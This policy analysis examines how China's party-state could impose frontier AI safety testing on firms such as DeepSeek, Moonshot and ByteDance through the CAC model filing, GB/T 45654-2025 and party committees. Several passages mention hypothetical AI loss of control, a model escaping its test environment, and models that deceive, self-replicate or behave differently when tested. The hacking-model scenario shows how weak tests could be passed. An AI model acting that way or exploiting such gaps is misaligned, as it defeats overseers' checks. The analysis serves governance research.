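# How the Chinese party-state could impose safety practice on AI firms

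## Who directs Chinese AI firms, and what Beijing means by safety

China's most capable AI models come from about half a dozen companies. None is a state-owned enterprise, but the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs (the party-state) have many ways, or channels, to change what these companies do. Officials can delay a launch, set up a party organisation inside the firm, take a shareholding, award contracts and grants, summon executives for a talk, or forbid an export. So far the party-state has used its channels over AI firms mostly to police content and build up industry, though its leaders now also speak of keeping AI under human control. Could it use the same channels to impose tests or limits for frontier risk? Frontier risk means severe harm from the most capable models, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of control, where an AI system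 acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

### The firms

Alibaba and Tencent are the large, established firms. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and is listed in New York and Hong Kong. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is listed in Hong Kong. Both also own stakes in the younger developers, so pressure on either company could affect those developers' models as well as its own.

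ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, is private. In early 2026, Contrary Research described its owners as a mix of Chinese and global investors. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, reportedly told staff that a listing is "not on the table at this time". Augment's *ByteDance reportable trades near $600B without an IPO* attributes the remark to Nikkei Asia, but it is a vendor's page and deserves modest weight. If the report is accurate, ByteDance will continue without the disclosures required of listed companies.

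DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company led by its founder Liang Wenfeng, is also private, but it took in a large amount of state money in October 2026, when it raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in its second funding round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting by the technology site 智东西, state investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, citing company records, lists the state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, an entity under Citic Securities, Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

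The state supplied 27% of the cash in this round. The new investors share a vehicle that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, so if the state's share of the vehicle matches its share of the cash, the round gave it a little under 5% of the company, not 27%.

Moonshot, a Beijing startup that Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters and nobody can recall them afterwards. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile among the backers. The company hopes to go public in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that, in the process of going public, Moonshot had to dismantle its overseas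 holding structure after a move by Chinese regulators.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, in 2019, and it began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Wang (2026), in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, lists several local government funds, Alibaba and Tencent among its backers. CGTN (2026) reports that state-owned capital from Beijing was among the eleven cornerstone investors, who agree to buy shares before an offering opens. Of the six firms, then, Z.ai has had local government money longest, and DeepSeek has recently taken the most from central state companies.

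### The bodies above them

At least two members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, have responsibility for AI. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees internet control. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, handles economic planning and science, and helps coordinate the big state-backed AI programmes through a different commission. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) treats this split as deliberate, with Xi balancing his senior officials' portfolios rather than putting AI under one chain of command. The leadership wants both growth and control, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judged that it was giving growth more weight in both its words and its actions.

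AI firms deal most often with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. It runs the filing, the procedure a provider completes before offering its own generative model to the public. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which largely explains why the agency wants chatbots to produce nothing that could trouble the party.

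Two other bodies treat the same firms mainly as an industry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets industrial policy and technical standards, and has a say over computing infrastructure and the purchase of foreign chips for state systems. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, steers investment and the building of data centres. Officials in both want Chinese AI to spread through the economy. The commission's role has lately grown beyond planning. Asia Society points to its part in cases where AI firms restructured overseas, and sees it gaining leverage wherever technology, capital and national security overlap.

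The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls, which makes it the natural home for any limit on what leaves the country. Its concern is trade, including how to answer foreign sanctions, and in sensitive cases the planning commission outranks it. The Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence and threats to the state. It has real expertise in cyber operations and shows little of its work in public. (The police ministry, a separate body, enforces network security and pursues cybercrime.)

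Local governments mostly want to produce leading AI firms. When Z.ai went public, the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented the listing as proof that the city stood "at the forefront of the global large AI model race". A city government that has invested in a firm and boasts of its success has some reason to protect it and little reason to slow it down.

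None of these bodies both specialises in judging what frontier models can do and has authority over the firms that make them. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap, and finds a version of it in Washington too. The people in China who can test what these models can do work elsewhere, at places like the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risk with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. Beijing's researchers have presented the China AI Safety and Development Association abroad as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it is a network of such places and does no testing of its own.

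### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials also use it for political and ideological security. An official who promises AI *anquan* may mean a chatbot that avoids discussing Taiwan's democracy, a server that hackers cannot enter, or an agent that its operator can switch off.

The standard for generative AI that came into force on 1 November 2025 illustrates the political sense of safety. It requires developers to guard against 31 listed risks. Some would be familiar in any country, but the China Media Project reports that the list puts violations of "core socialist values" first, including undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, which a key body in the drafting of the standard helped write, treats talk of Taiwan's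 democratisation as a threat to national unity. When the China Media Project tried that question on a Zhipu model, the model answered that Taiwan has no such process.

The technical sense of safety appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, since followed by a version 3.0. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and China's computer emergency response centre issued it under the CAC's guidance. The framework recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also advises developers to leave sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. These measures concern what an AI system might do or help someone do, regardless of the political views it expresses. Developers may ignore this guidance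 without breaking any rule.

The CAC backs both documents, and observers disagree about which one reflects how Chinese firms think. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the official English version as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project objects that ten of the seventeen contributed to the content standard, and that they probably used *anquan* in the same sense as the standard does.

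Colville's fact is relevant but not conclusive, because a company can help write rules on political speech and still worry that its model might help someone make a pathogen. Which meaning of safety is backed by orders matters more to how the state could impose safety practice, and the two sides disagree less about that than they seem to. Sheehan and Singer, who take the technical documents seriously, also say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

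### What Xi said in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Chinese industry's annual showcase. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" and said that governance must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also encouraged open source and objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security. He did not assign the safety measures to any agency or set a date for them. The official English translation of *anquan* is inconsistent. AI should be "secure and controllable" in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another, presumably for the same Chinese phrase.

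In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, several specialists interpret Xi's speech differently. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that this was Xi's first known use of "loss of control" (*shikong*) about AI in particular, though in January he had raised it about future technologies in general. The term "controllable" (*kekong*), by contrast, has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Yet Arcesati doubts that the leadership shares Western safety researchers' fear of a system whose goals differ from its makers'. The phrase "inherent risks" could hint at concern about flaws in the models themselves. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, points to a broader idea,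 that people should keep their judgment and power in an age of AI.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group puts more weight on the placement of the safety passage in Xi's speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it as a formality. Xi gave it a prominent place, days after dwelling on it at a national science conference, and Lu reads this as a subtle but real change of stance. She attributes the change to Chinese models coming close to the frontier, since a country that wants to lead on AI has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. She noted that, at the time, China still required little of the developers of foundation models, the large general models on which applications run.

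Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, saw the speech mainly as a sign of coming regulation. She expected more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what providers may release, even though Xi was clearly not ready to give up open source.

Part of this disagreement is about motive, which a speech can hardly settle. Framework 2.0 slightly supports the technical reading, since experts working under the CAC had written about loss of control, including circuit breakers, ten months before Xi did. The journal essay is evidence against that reading. Schaefer's forecast could be right under either reading. A government that wants only to look responsible abroad might still order tests, and a sincerely worried one might not if no agency takes on the job. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at the conference, noticed that officials there spoke in careful language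 that companies would later interpret and might gain from following. That is already a channel of influence, but a weak one, and it would probably not get a firm to run an expensive test it would rather skip.

### Five questions for any channel

Whether a stronger channel could do that depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who holds it? Officials look for what their own agency answers for. Propaganda officials will look for forbidden speech, and a city investment fund will look at the share price.
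2. Which firms does it reach? Some channels cover every provider in the country, others a single company.
3. Which stage of a model's life does it touch? A firm trains a model, uses it internally, perhaps releases the weights, and offers a service to the public. Loss of control could begin during internal use, before any customer has seen the model. Once the weights are out, a later order cannot bring them back.
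4. What information does it yield? To set a limit on dangerous capabilities, somebody has to know what the model can do, and a business licence or a list of shareholders won't tell them.
5. What penalty backs it? This can be anything from a ban on launching down to a frown.

A channel can do well on one of these and be useless on another. Every company that wants to offer its own model to the Chinese public must complete the filing. A company that doesn't cannot legally launch, which is about as heavy a penalty as a consumer business can face. But the requirement applies only when a model is offered to the public. A firm's engineers may have been running a model internally for months, with access to the firm's own code, without the firm ever having filed it.

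Regulators got Moonshot, one of China's most valuable startups, to rebuild its ownership structure from the top down, with its stock-market listing at stake. They clearly have power over the company. They learned who owns Moonshot and through which companies, but the restructuring didn't require anyone to find out whether its Kimi model can plan a cyberattack.

The new state shareholders in DeepSeek could in principle act earlier, because an investor can ask about a model before the firm trains it. But they own only a small share of one company, and a telephone carrier or a brokerage may not know what to ask. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would know, but it has no power to penalize firms. If it told a developer that a model gives real help with a pathogen, the developer could still publish the weights.

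## Model filing: the test before public launch

The filing requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Under Article 17, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This roughly means services that could sway what people think or help them act together.

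No regulation defines the phrase, and officials apply it broadly. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice it covers every AI service open to the public. That includes chatbots, image generators and the programming interfaces (APIs) that let outside software call a model. Foreign companies have to file too. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

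### From registry to licence

As written, Article 17 created nothing new. It refers back to the algorithm registry, an online system that the CAC set up under its 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms. Those rules give a company ten working days after starting a service to report its algorithm, so the registry looks like simple record-keeping. For generative models, however, the CAC added a second, much harder procedure. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed it in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. One of the lawyers said of its legal basis, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Two years later, Pi and colleagues still found no explicit legal basis for the procedure's offline consultations and testing.

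A company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It enters its algorithm in the online registry. It supplies a business licence, names a person responsible for the algorithm and fills in the CAC's self-assessment template for that type of algorithm. Many products need nothing more.
2. If the product is open to the public, the company goes on to the large-model filing, which it handles with the CAC's office in its province. It hands over a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
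3. It opens test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had contracted this testing out to other organisations, which remain unidentified.
4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model on selected examples and submits it again. This can take several rounds.
5. The filing goes through at the central CAC, which publishes the service on a periodic list with a filing number.

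Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices test models themselves, while others said the offices only forward the papers to Beijing. Practice may well differ between provinces. The lawyers agreed that whoever does the testing looks at content first.

Applications that only call an already filed model go through a simpler process, in which the local CAC office registers them and issues a separate number. All live applications must show users which filed or registered model they run on, and the filing or registration number.

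Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many firms now merely register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan thought it worked more like a licence, because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. A startup that is still adjusting its model six months after the planned launch has in effect been refused, although one lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail because it can always try again. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so how often firms are refused in this way is unknown.

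This matters for frontier risk because officials could use a licensing requirement to hold back a dangerous model, while a register could only show them that it exists.

### What the tests measure

Companies prepare for the filing with the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), which lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are kinds of content that violate core socialist values, such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, and "false and harmful information". Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

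The company writes its own question banks and tests its own model, or pays someone else to do it. The standard's reference methods set these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of it |
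| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | no more than 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses all political questions. The bank of questions the model should answer has to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

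The pass marks are averages across all the risks, so a model could fail every question on one risk and still pass. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks. If a 2,000-question bank has 50 on terrorism and extremism, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that failed them all could still score 97.5%. It could also pass the refusal test, which draws 300 questions from a bank of 500. If that bank has the minimum of 20 questions on the risk, about 12 would be drawn, and the model may get 15 wrong. However, officials with a test account can ask anything, and they would be very unlikely to approve a chatbot that praised terrorists.

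The 90% requirement applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, so a company can't pass by adding a keyword blocker to a model that would otherwise fail.

The standard also covers the developer's own security. Companies must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves), audit their code, and separate the system that trains the model from the one that serves users. These measures protect the model from attackers but don't test how well the model itself could carry out attacks.

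### How a technical document became an entry requirement

The standard grew out of a technical document, TC260-003, that the cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A technical document ranks below a national standard, but the committee tied this one to the filing from the start. The National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) said that a company going through the filing should assess itself clause by clause and submit the report. If the company did the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign. The question banks, samples and pass marks were already nearly the same as today's.

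A draft national standard followed in May 2024. The final version came out in April 2025 and took effect that November. The "T" in GB/T marks it as a recommended standard, so companies are not legally required to follow it. But they do need the CAC's acceptance, and Pi and colleagues describe the standard as the de facto benchmark for getting it. A company that preferred its own methods would have to persuade the CAC to accept them. The standard's introduction also lists support for "filing and registration management" among its purposes.

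The 2024 document included a paragraph on long-term risks that would fit in a Western laboratory's safety policy. Providers were to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and be cautious about systems that might deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. They were also to focus on the danger that people might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits this paragraph. Its list of 31 risks repeats the old one almost word for word and includes none of these dangers.

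The deletion removed nothing that companies had been assessed on. The paragraph was in chapter 4 of the old document, among the general provisions, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could get full marks without considering self-replication. The drafters may have dropped the paragraph because the new standard comes with a test method for nearly every requirement, and "pay close attention" is hard to score. The same committee's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 took up the subject a few months later. But the deletion removed the only mention of these dangers in a document tied to the filing, and with it the obvious place to add a test.

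### How many services file, and what happens to those that don't

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The CAC's latest count is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026 (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

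The pace has picked up during 2026. The CAC accepted 48 services in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October, or more than two a day. Much of the work falls on a few provincial offices. Beijing alone had 279 filed services by 19 August, according to CCTV's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), when the national total was around 1,100. Pi and colleagues doubt whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, and the volume of filings is some reason to share that doubt.

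Local governments want more filings. Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register. Like cities that have invested in AI firms, it has little reason to want a harder test.

A company that skips the filing risks being unable to launch, losing its app or paying a fine, and in extreme cases the people responsible can face criminal charges. The CAC's published results for 2026 show a very large number of removals but rather mild individual penalties. In April it began a campaign against abuses in AI applications, whose named targets included unfiled and unregistered models. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reported that officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products by early July. That figure also covers cases of weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels, so it is unclear how many of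 the products were dealt with because they lacked a filing.

In September the CAC published ten typical enforcement cases, two of them about AI. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes them without naming the firms. A company in Sichuan ran a WeChat mini-program that offered chat and image generation. China's labelling rules require AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, with information such as the provider's identity. The Sichuan program had neither, and the company had not carried out the required security assessment. Officials ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed users' questions to several large models, also without an assessment. Officials warned the company, ordered it to fix the problem, and disciplined the people responsible.

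Neither company paid a fine, though six of the other eight cases in the batch, which involved matters such as hacked websites and misused personal data, ended in fines. The two AI firms built a service on other companies' models or ran a small program, and neither is close to being one of the half-dozen leading developers. For a leading developer, a delayed launch is probably a bigger threat than a fine. App stores add to that threat at almost no cost to the state. Huawei's store now checks AI apps for a filing and for labels, and Pi and colleagues found that some stores had already removed apps that did not comply.

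### A model that can hack

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software and writing programs that exploit them. The laboratory wants to offer the model as a chatbot in China and publish its weights.

The laboratory has to filter its training data for illegal and unhealthy content, which might or might not include a manual on breaking into servers. Internal use needs no filing, so if the model tried to break out of its test environment in the months before launch, the filing process would not alert officials.

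Then the laboratory files the chatbot. Hacking isn't named among the 31 risks, but requests for malware could go under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which needs at least 50 questions. Suppose the laboratory has a bank of 2,000 questions, with 50 in this category, and 25 of those ask for malware. About a dozen of the 25 would come up in a draw of 1,000. The test doesn't check whether the model can write malware that works. A model that refuses all of these requests gets full marks, while one that answers them all loses a little over one percentage point and still passes.

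The tests measure what the model will write in reply to a direct request, and they cover hacking requests only thinly. They don't measure how good the model is at hacking. To measure that, a tester would have to give it tools and a practice network and see how far it gets, or check how much more an amateur can do with its help. The standard also doesn't test whether the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

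Some researchers take a more generous view. Pi and colleagues say the large-model filing is concerned with the "latent technical capability and structural risk" of the models themselves. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) see the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose capability-based safety standards. They are right that regulators will set a number and make companies meet it, but every number in the table above counts bad data, bad answers or refusals. Zhang and colleagues also say that existing rules mainly address content and security harms rather than catastrophes, and the text of the standard supports that judgment better than it supports their reading of the thresholds.

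Chinese researchers do measure models' hacking ability. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two high risk. Zhang and colleagues note that one of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code out of a model. That is much closer to what a test should measure, but the test was not part of the filing, and no launch depended on it.

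The standard's definition of a provider also doesn't clearly oblige a laboratory to finish its filing before it uploads a model's weights. It covers anyone who offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A downloadable file is neither kind of interface, though an ambitious regulator might argue that the "etc." covers it. Anyone who has the weights can also train away the refusals that earned the model full marks. And a company can watch for misuse on its own servers, but not when a copy runs on someone else's computer. Xinhua reports that MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, now detects and blocks people who use its AI to write viruses or phishing software, which it couldn't do for a downloaded copy.

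During the 2026 campaign, the CAC had nine open datasets taken down for breaking the rules, so officials will act against material in public repositories when they object to it. The gap over weights probably has more to do with the filing's purpose than with what the CAC can do.

The laboratory could also avoid the filing more simply, by putting the new model into a chatbot that it filed a year ago. The standard calls for a new safety assessment after an important update, but the company carries it out in-house. The company must also report changes to its filed information within ten working days. In September and October 2026 the CAC's notice recorded one such change, among more than a thousand filed services. Chinese companies surely upgraded more than one model in those two months, so most upgrades seem not to appear in the public notices. Yet a new version is where one would expect a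 jump in hacking ability.

### What a frontier test would take

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and to make each frontier developer have a frontier safety policy. In this document, the company states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what level would be alarming, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. They argue that such a policy would fit China's emergency law, which divides disaster management into four phases. Setting the thresholds would belong to the first phase, prevention and preparedness, and running the tests would belong to the second, monitoring and early warning. The state's emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

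They want the policies to be compulsory because companies have not reliably kept voluntary promises. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Western companies have gone back on promises too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate.

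To build any of this into the filing, the state would first need a written standard. The last one, TC260-003, took twenty months to go from technical document to national standard in force, which is a long time in AI. But it shaped filings long before it became a national standard, and a new technical document on hacking and biological weapons could do the same. The committee wouldn't have to start from nothing, since it published a draft plan for a system of AI safety standards in January 2025. The easiest first step might not need a new test, because the CAC could ask firms to attach the results of tests they have already run. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly evaluated its own models for self-replication and offensive hacking without publishing the results.

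An official with a chatbot account can judge an essay on Taiwan, but testing whether a model can help with hacking also takes specialists, computing power and preferably a version of the model with its refusals switched off. The thirty-odd provincial offices can't all have these, and they don't need them, because only a few companies make models near the frontier. One or two national centres could test those models, perhaps at the institutes that already do such work. The other thousand-odd services could go through as they do now. According to one of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed, the CAC was already considering in 2024 whether to sort models by risk and put only the riskier ones through the full procedure. It was considering this because of its workload, but the same sorting would work for safety testing.

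Thresholds are harder to set, because a model must score above 90% to pass the content test, while a high score on a hacking test is a warning sign. An average score is also nearly useless for hacking, since a single working attack on a power grid would be enough to cause serious harm. The framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines" that call for more safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a release. The CAC would have to decide what to do with a model that crosses one of these lines. It usually tells the company to adjust the model and come back, which works for a chatbot that gives an unapproved account of history. This works much less well for hacking ability, which is hard to train out of a model without making it worse at programming. Officials would need an option between approval and endless delay, such as letting the company run the model as a monitored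 service while keeping the weights private.

Finally, the filing requirement would have to depend on something other than whether the public can talk to the model. A trigger based on the computing power used in training, or on the results of a short first test, would catch a dangerous model earlier. The CAC has stretched its rules before, and it could probably ask companies that file a chatbot whether they plan to publish the weights, and make them wait. But when a company keeps a model for its own engineers, officials have no application to delay, and only a new rule could require one.

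## Party committees inside private firms: ByteDance since 2018

Some of the engineers who use a new model inside a company are probably members of the Communist Party, and the party's rules call for a party organisation there. That organisation could in principle hear about a dangerous model months before the CAC does.

### What the rules give a party organisation

Article 30 of the party constitution requires a party organisation in every workplace with at least three full party members, including enterprises, schools, hospitals and research institutes (China Daily, 2023). A firm gets a branch or a full party committee, depending partly on how many party members it has, and the party organisation one level up must approve it. The members elect the committee for three to five years. The level above must also approve the secretary and deputy secretaries, so the party outside the firm can veto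 who runs its committee.

Part of that outside supervision of internet firms in Beijing comes through an industry body, the Beijing Internet Association. According to Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, the association is charged with guiding the firms' "party building", the party's term for setting up its units and keeping them active.

State law backs the party's rule. Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides for a party organisation in every company, in line with the party constitution, and requires the company to supply the "necessary conditions" for its activities.

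These rules give a committee much less power in a private firm than in a state-owned one. In a state-owned enterprise, the committee is supposed to "discuss and decide on major issues", and Article 170 of the Company Law gives it a "leading role". In a private firm, it carries out party policy, leads the trade union and the youth league, and is meant to "guide and oversee" the firm's compliance with the law. The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, describes the committee's role as political guidance and adds no decision-making power.

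The party committee's duty to oversee whether the firm obeys the law could become useful for safety. If the state made tests of frontier models compulsory, a committee would have good grounds to ask whether the firm had run them. While the tests are voluntary, it has to rely on its vaguer duty to carry out party policy.

### The joke app

In early 2018 ByteDance was best known in China for Toutiao, a news app whose algorithms chose what each user saw. On 29 March state television reported problems with Toutiao's advertisements. Beijing's commercial authorities fined the company 944,000 yuan (about $150,000), according to CGTN's *Toutiao CEO apologizes for vulgar content found on its jokes app*. On 4 April the state media regulator announced "rectification measures" against Toutiao. The app then had to be withdrawn from China's app stores for three weeks, though the South China Morning Post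 reported that existing users kept their access.

On 10 April the regulator ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, an app for jokes and silly videos. It had 17 million users, according to Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018). In a short notice, which China Digital Times reproduces from a New York Times report, the regulator complained that vulgar content had "caused strong dislike among internet users".

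Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, posted an apology at about four the next morning. The China Media Project, which translated it, compares it to a *jiantao*, the self-criticism that people in political trouble make before the party. Zhang blamed his company's weak grasp of the "four consciousnesses", Xi's slogan about political loyalty, and wrote that technology must follow socialist core values. He said the app would close for good, although Caixin had described the regulator's order as indefinite.

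His list of remedies began with stronger party building and political education for the whole staff. He also promised to distribute more content from official media, strengthen the editor-in-chief's responsibility, and raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Outsiders could later ask whether he had met the reviewer target, but he set no numerical target for party building.

ByteDance already had a party committee when this happened. Johnson, citing the party newspaper Study Times, dates its first branch to October 2014 and its committee to April 2017, with branches in content review, public affairs and technical support. The committee had existed for a year and had not kept the company out of trouble, even with a branch in content review. Its members may not have objected to the jokes, or management may not have listened to them. ByteDance gave in to a regulator that could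 take its apps off the market, and more party building was one of the concessions it offered.

### What the committee has done since

After the crackdown, the company's chief editor, Zhang Fuping, also began appearing in public as its party secretary. He had joined in 2016 as Toutiao's deputy chief editor. Johnson found that ByteDance's website did not list him as party secretary in either Chinese or English.

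The committee most clearly gained power in 2020, when the Beijing office of the CAC got ByteDance to set up an "internet content security committee". Party members were to act as "gatekeepers" for content and to oversee editing, auditing, technology, products and marketing. The Financial Times refers to a "content safety committee". This may well be the same body, since *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety". The Beijing office also prescribed a single post combining party secretary, editor-in-chief and vice president. In April 2021 Zhang Fuping joined the board of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, when the state took a 1% stake in the subsidiary.

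Most of what Johnson documents about the party's role inside ByteDance concerns what users may see and say. It is hard to tell how much of Zhang Fuping's influence came from his party post, since a chief editor can have a video removed whether or not he is party secretary. The CAC can also instruct the company without going through the committee. Johnson, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that insiders said the CAC told ByteDance at a meeting to put more people on censorship after the protests against lockdowns in late 2022.

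Johnson's account ends in 2023, and he warns that nobody can independently verify the online sources behind it. Some have disappeared, including pages about party activities at ByteDance on the Beijing Internet Association's website. TikTok's chief operating officer told the US Senate in 2022 that none of its leaders in the United States or Singapore belonged to the party. Even if that is true, it is not evidence about the committee in Beijing.

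### Party clauses in company charters

ByteDance distributes news, so the party has more reason to watch it than most companies. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, studied a broader group, all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. In 2015 the party began a campaign to get state-owned firms to write its role into their charters, and the agency that holds the state's shares later circulated model clauses. Lin and Milhaupt searched the companies' disclosures from 2015 to 2018 and recorded which of ten model clauses each had adopted.

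About 90% of the state-owned firms adopted at least some clauses, although the policy was compulsory for all of them. Of the 2,438 private firms, 143 (just under 6%) also did, although Lin and Milhaupt found no public request for them to do so. The table shows how often the adopting firms included some of the main clauses.

| Clause | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sets up a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
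| The firm pays for party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| The chairman is also party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

The third clause would probably matter most when an AI firm decides whether to release a model. Only about 53 private firms, roughly 2% of those in the sample, had adopted it. Information technology had one of the lowest adoption rates of any industry. About 16% of its firms, state-owned and private together, had adopted any party clauses, compared with 30% of all companies.

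Lin and Milhaupt conclude that private firms mostly used the clauses to signal loyalty. Having a politically connected director or chief executive made a private firm nearly three percentage points more likely to adopt them, a large increase given the average of 6%. But large private firms chose clauses in much the same pattern as state-owned firms, so a company as large as Alibaba or Tencent might not stop at symbolic ones.

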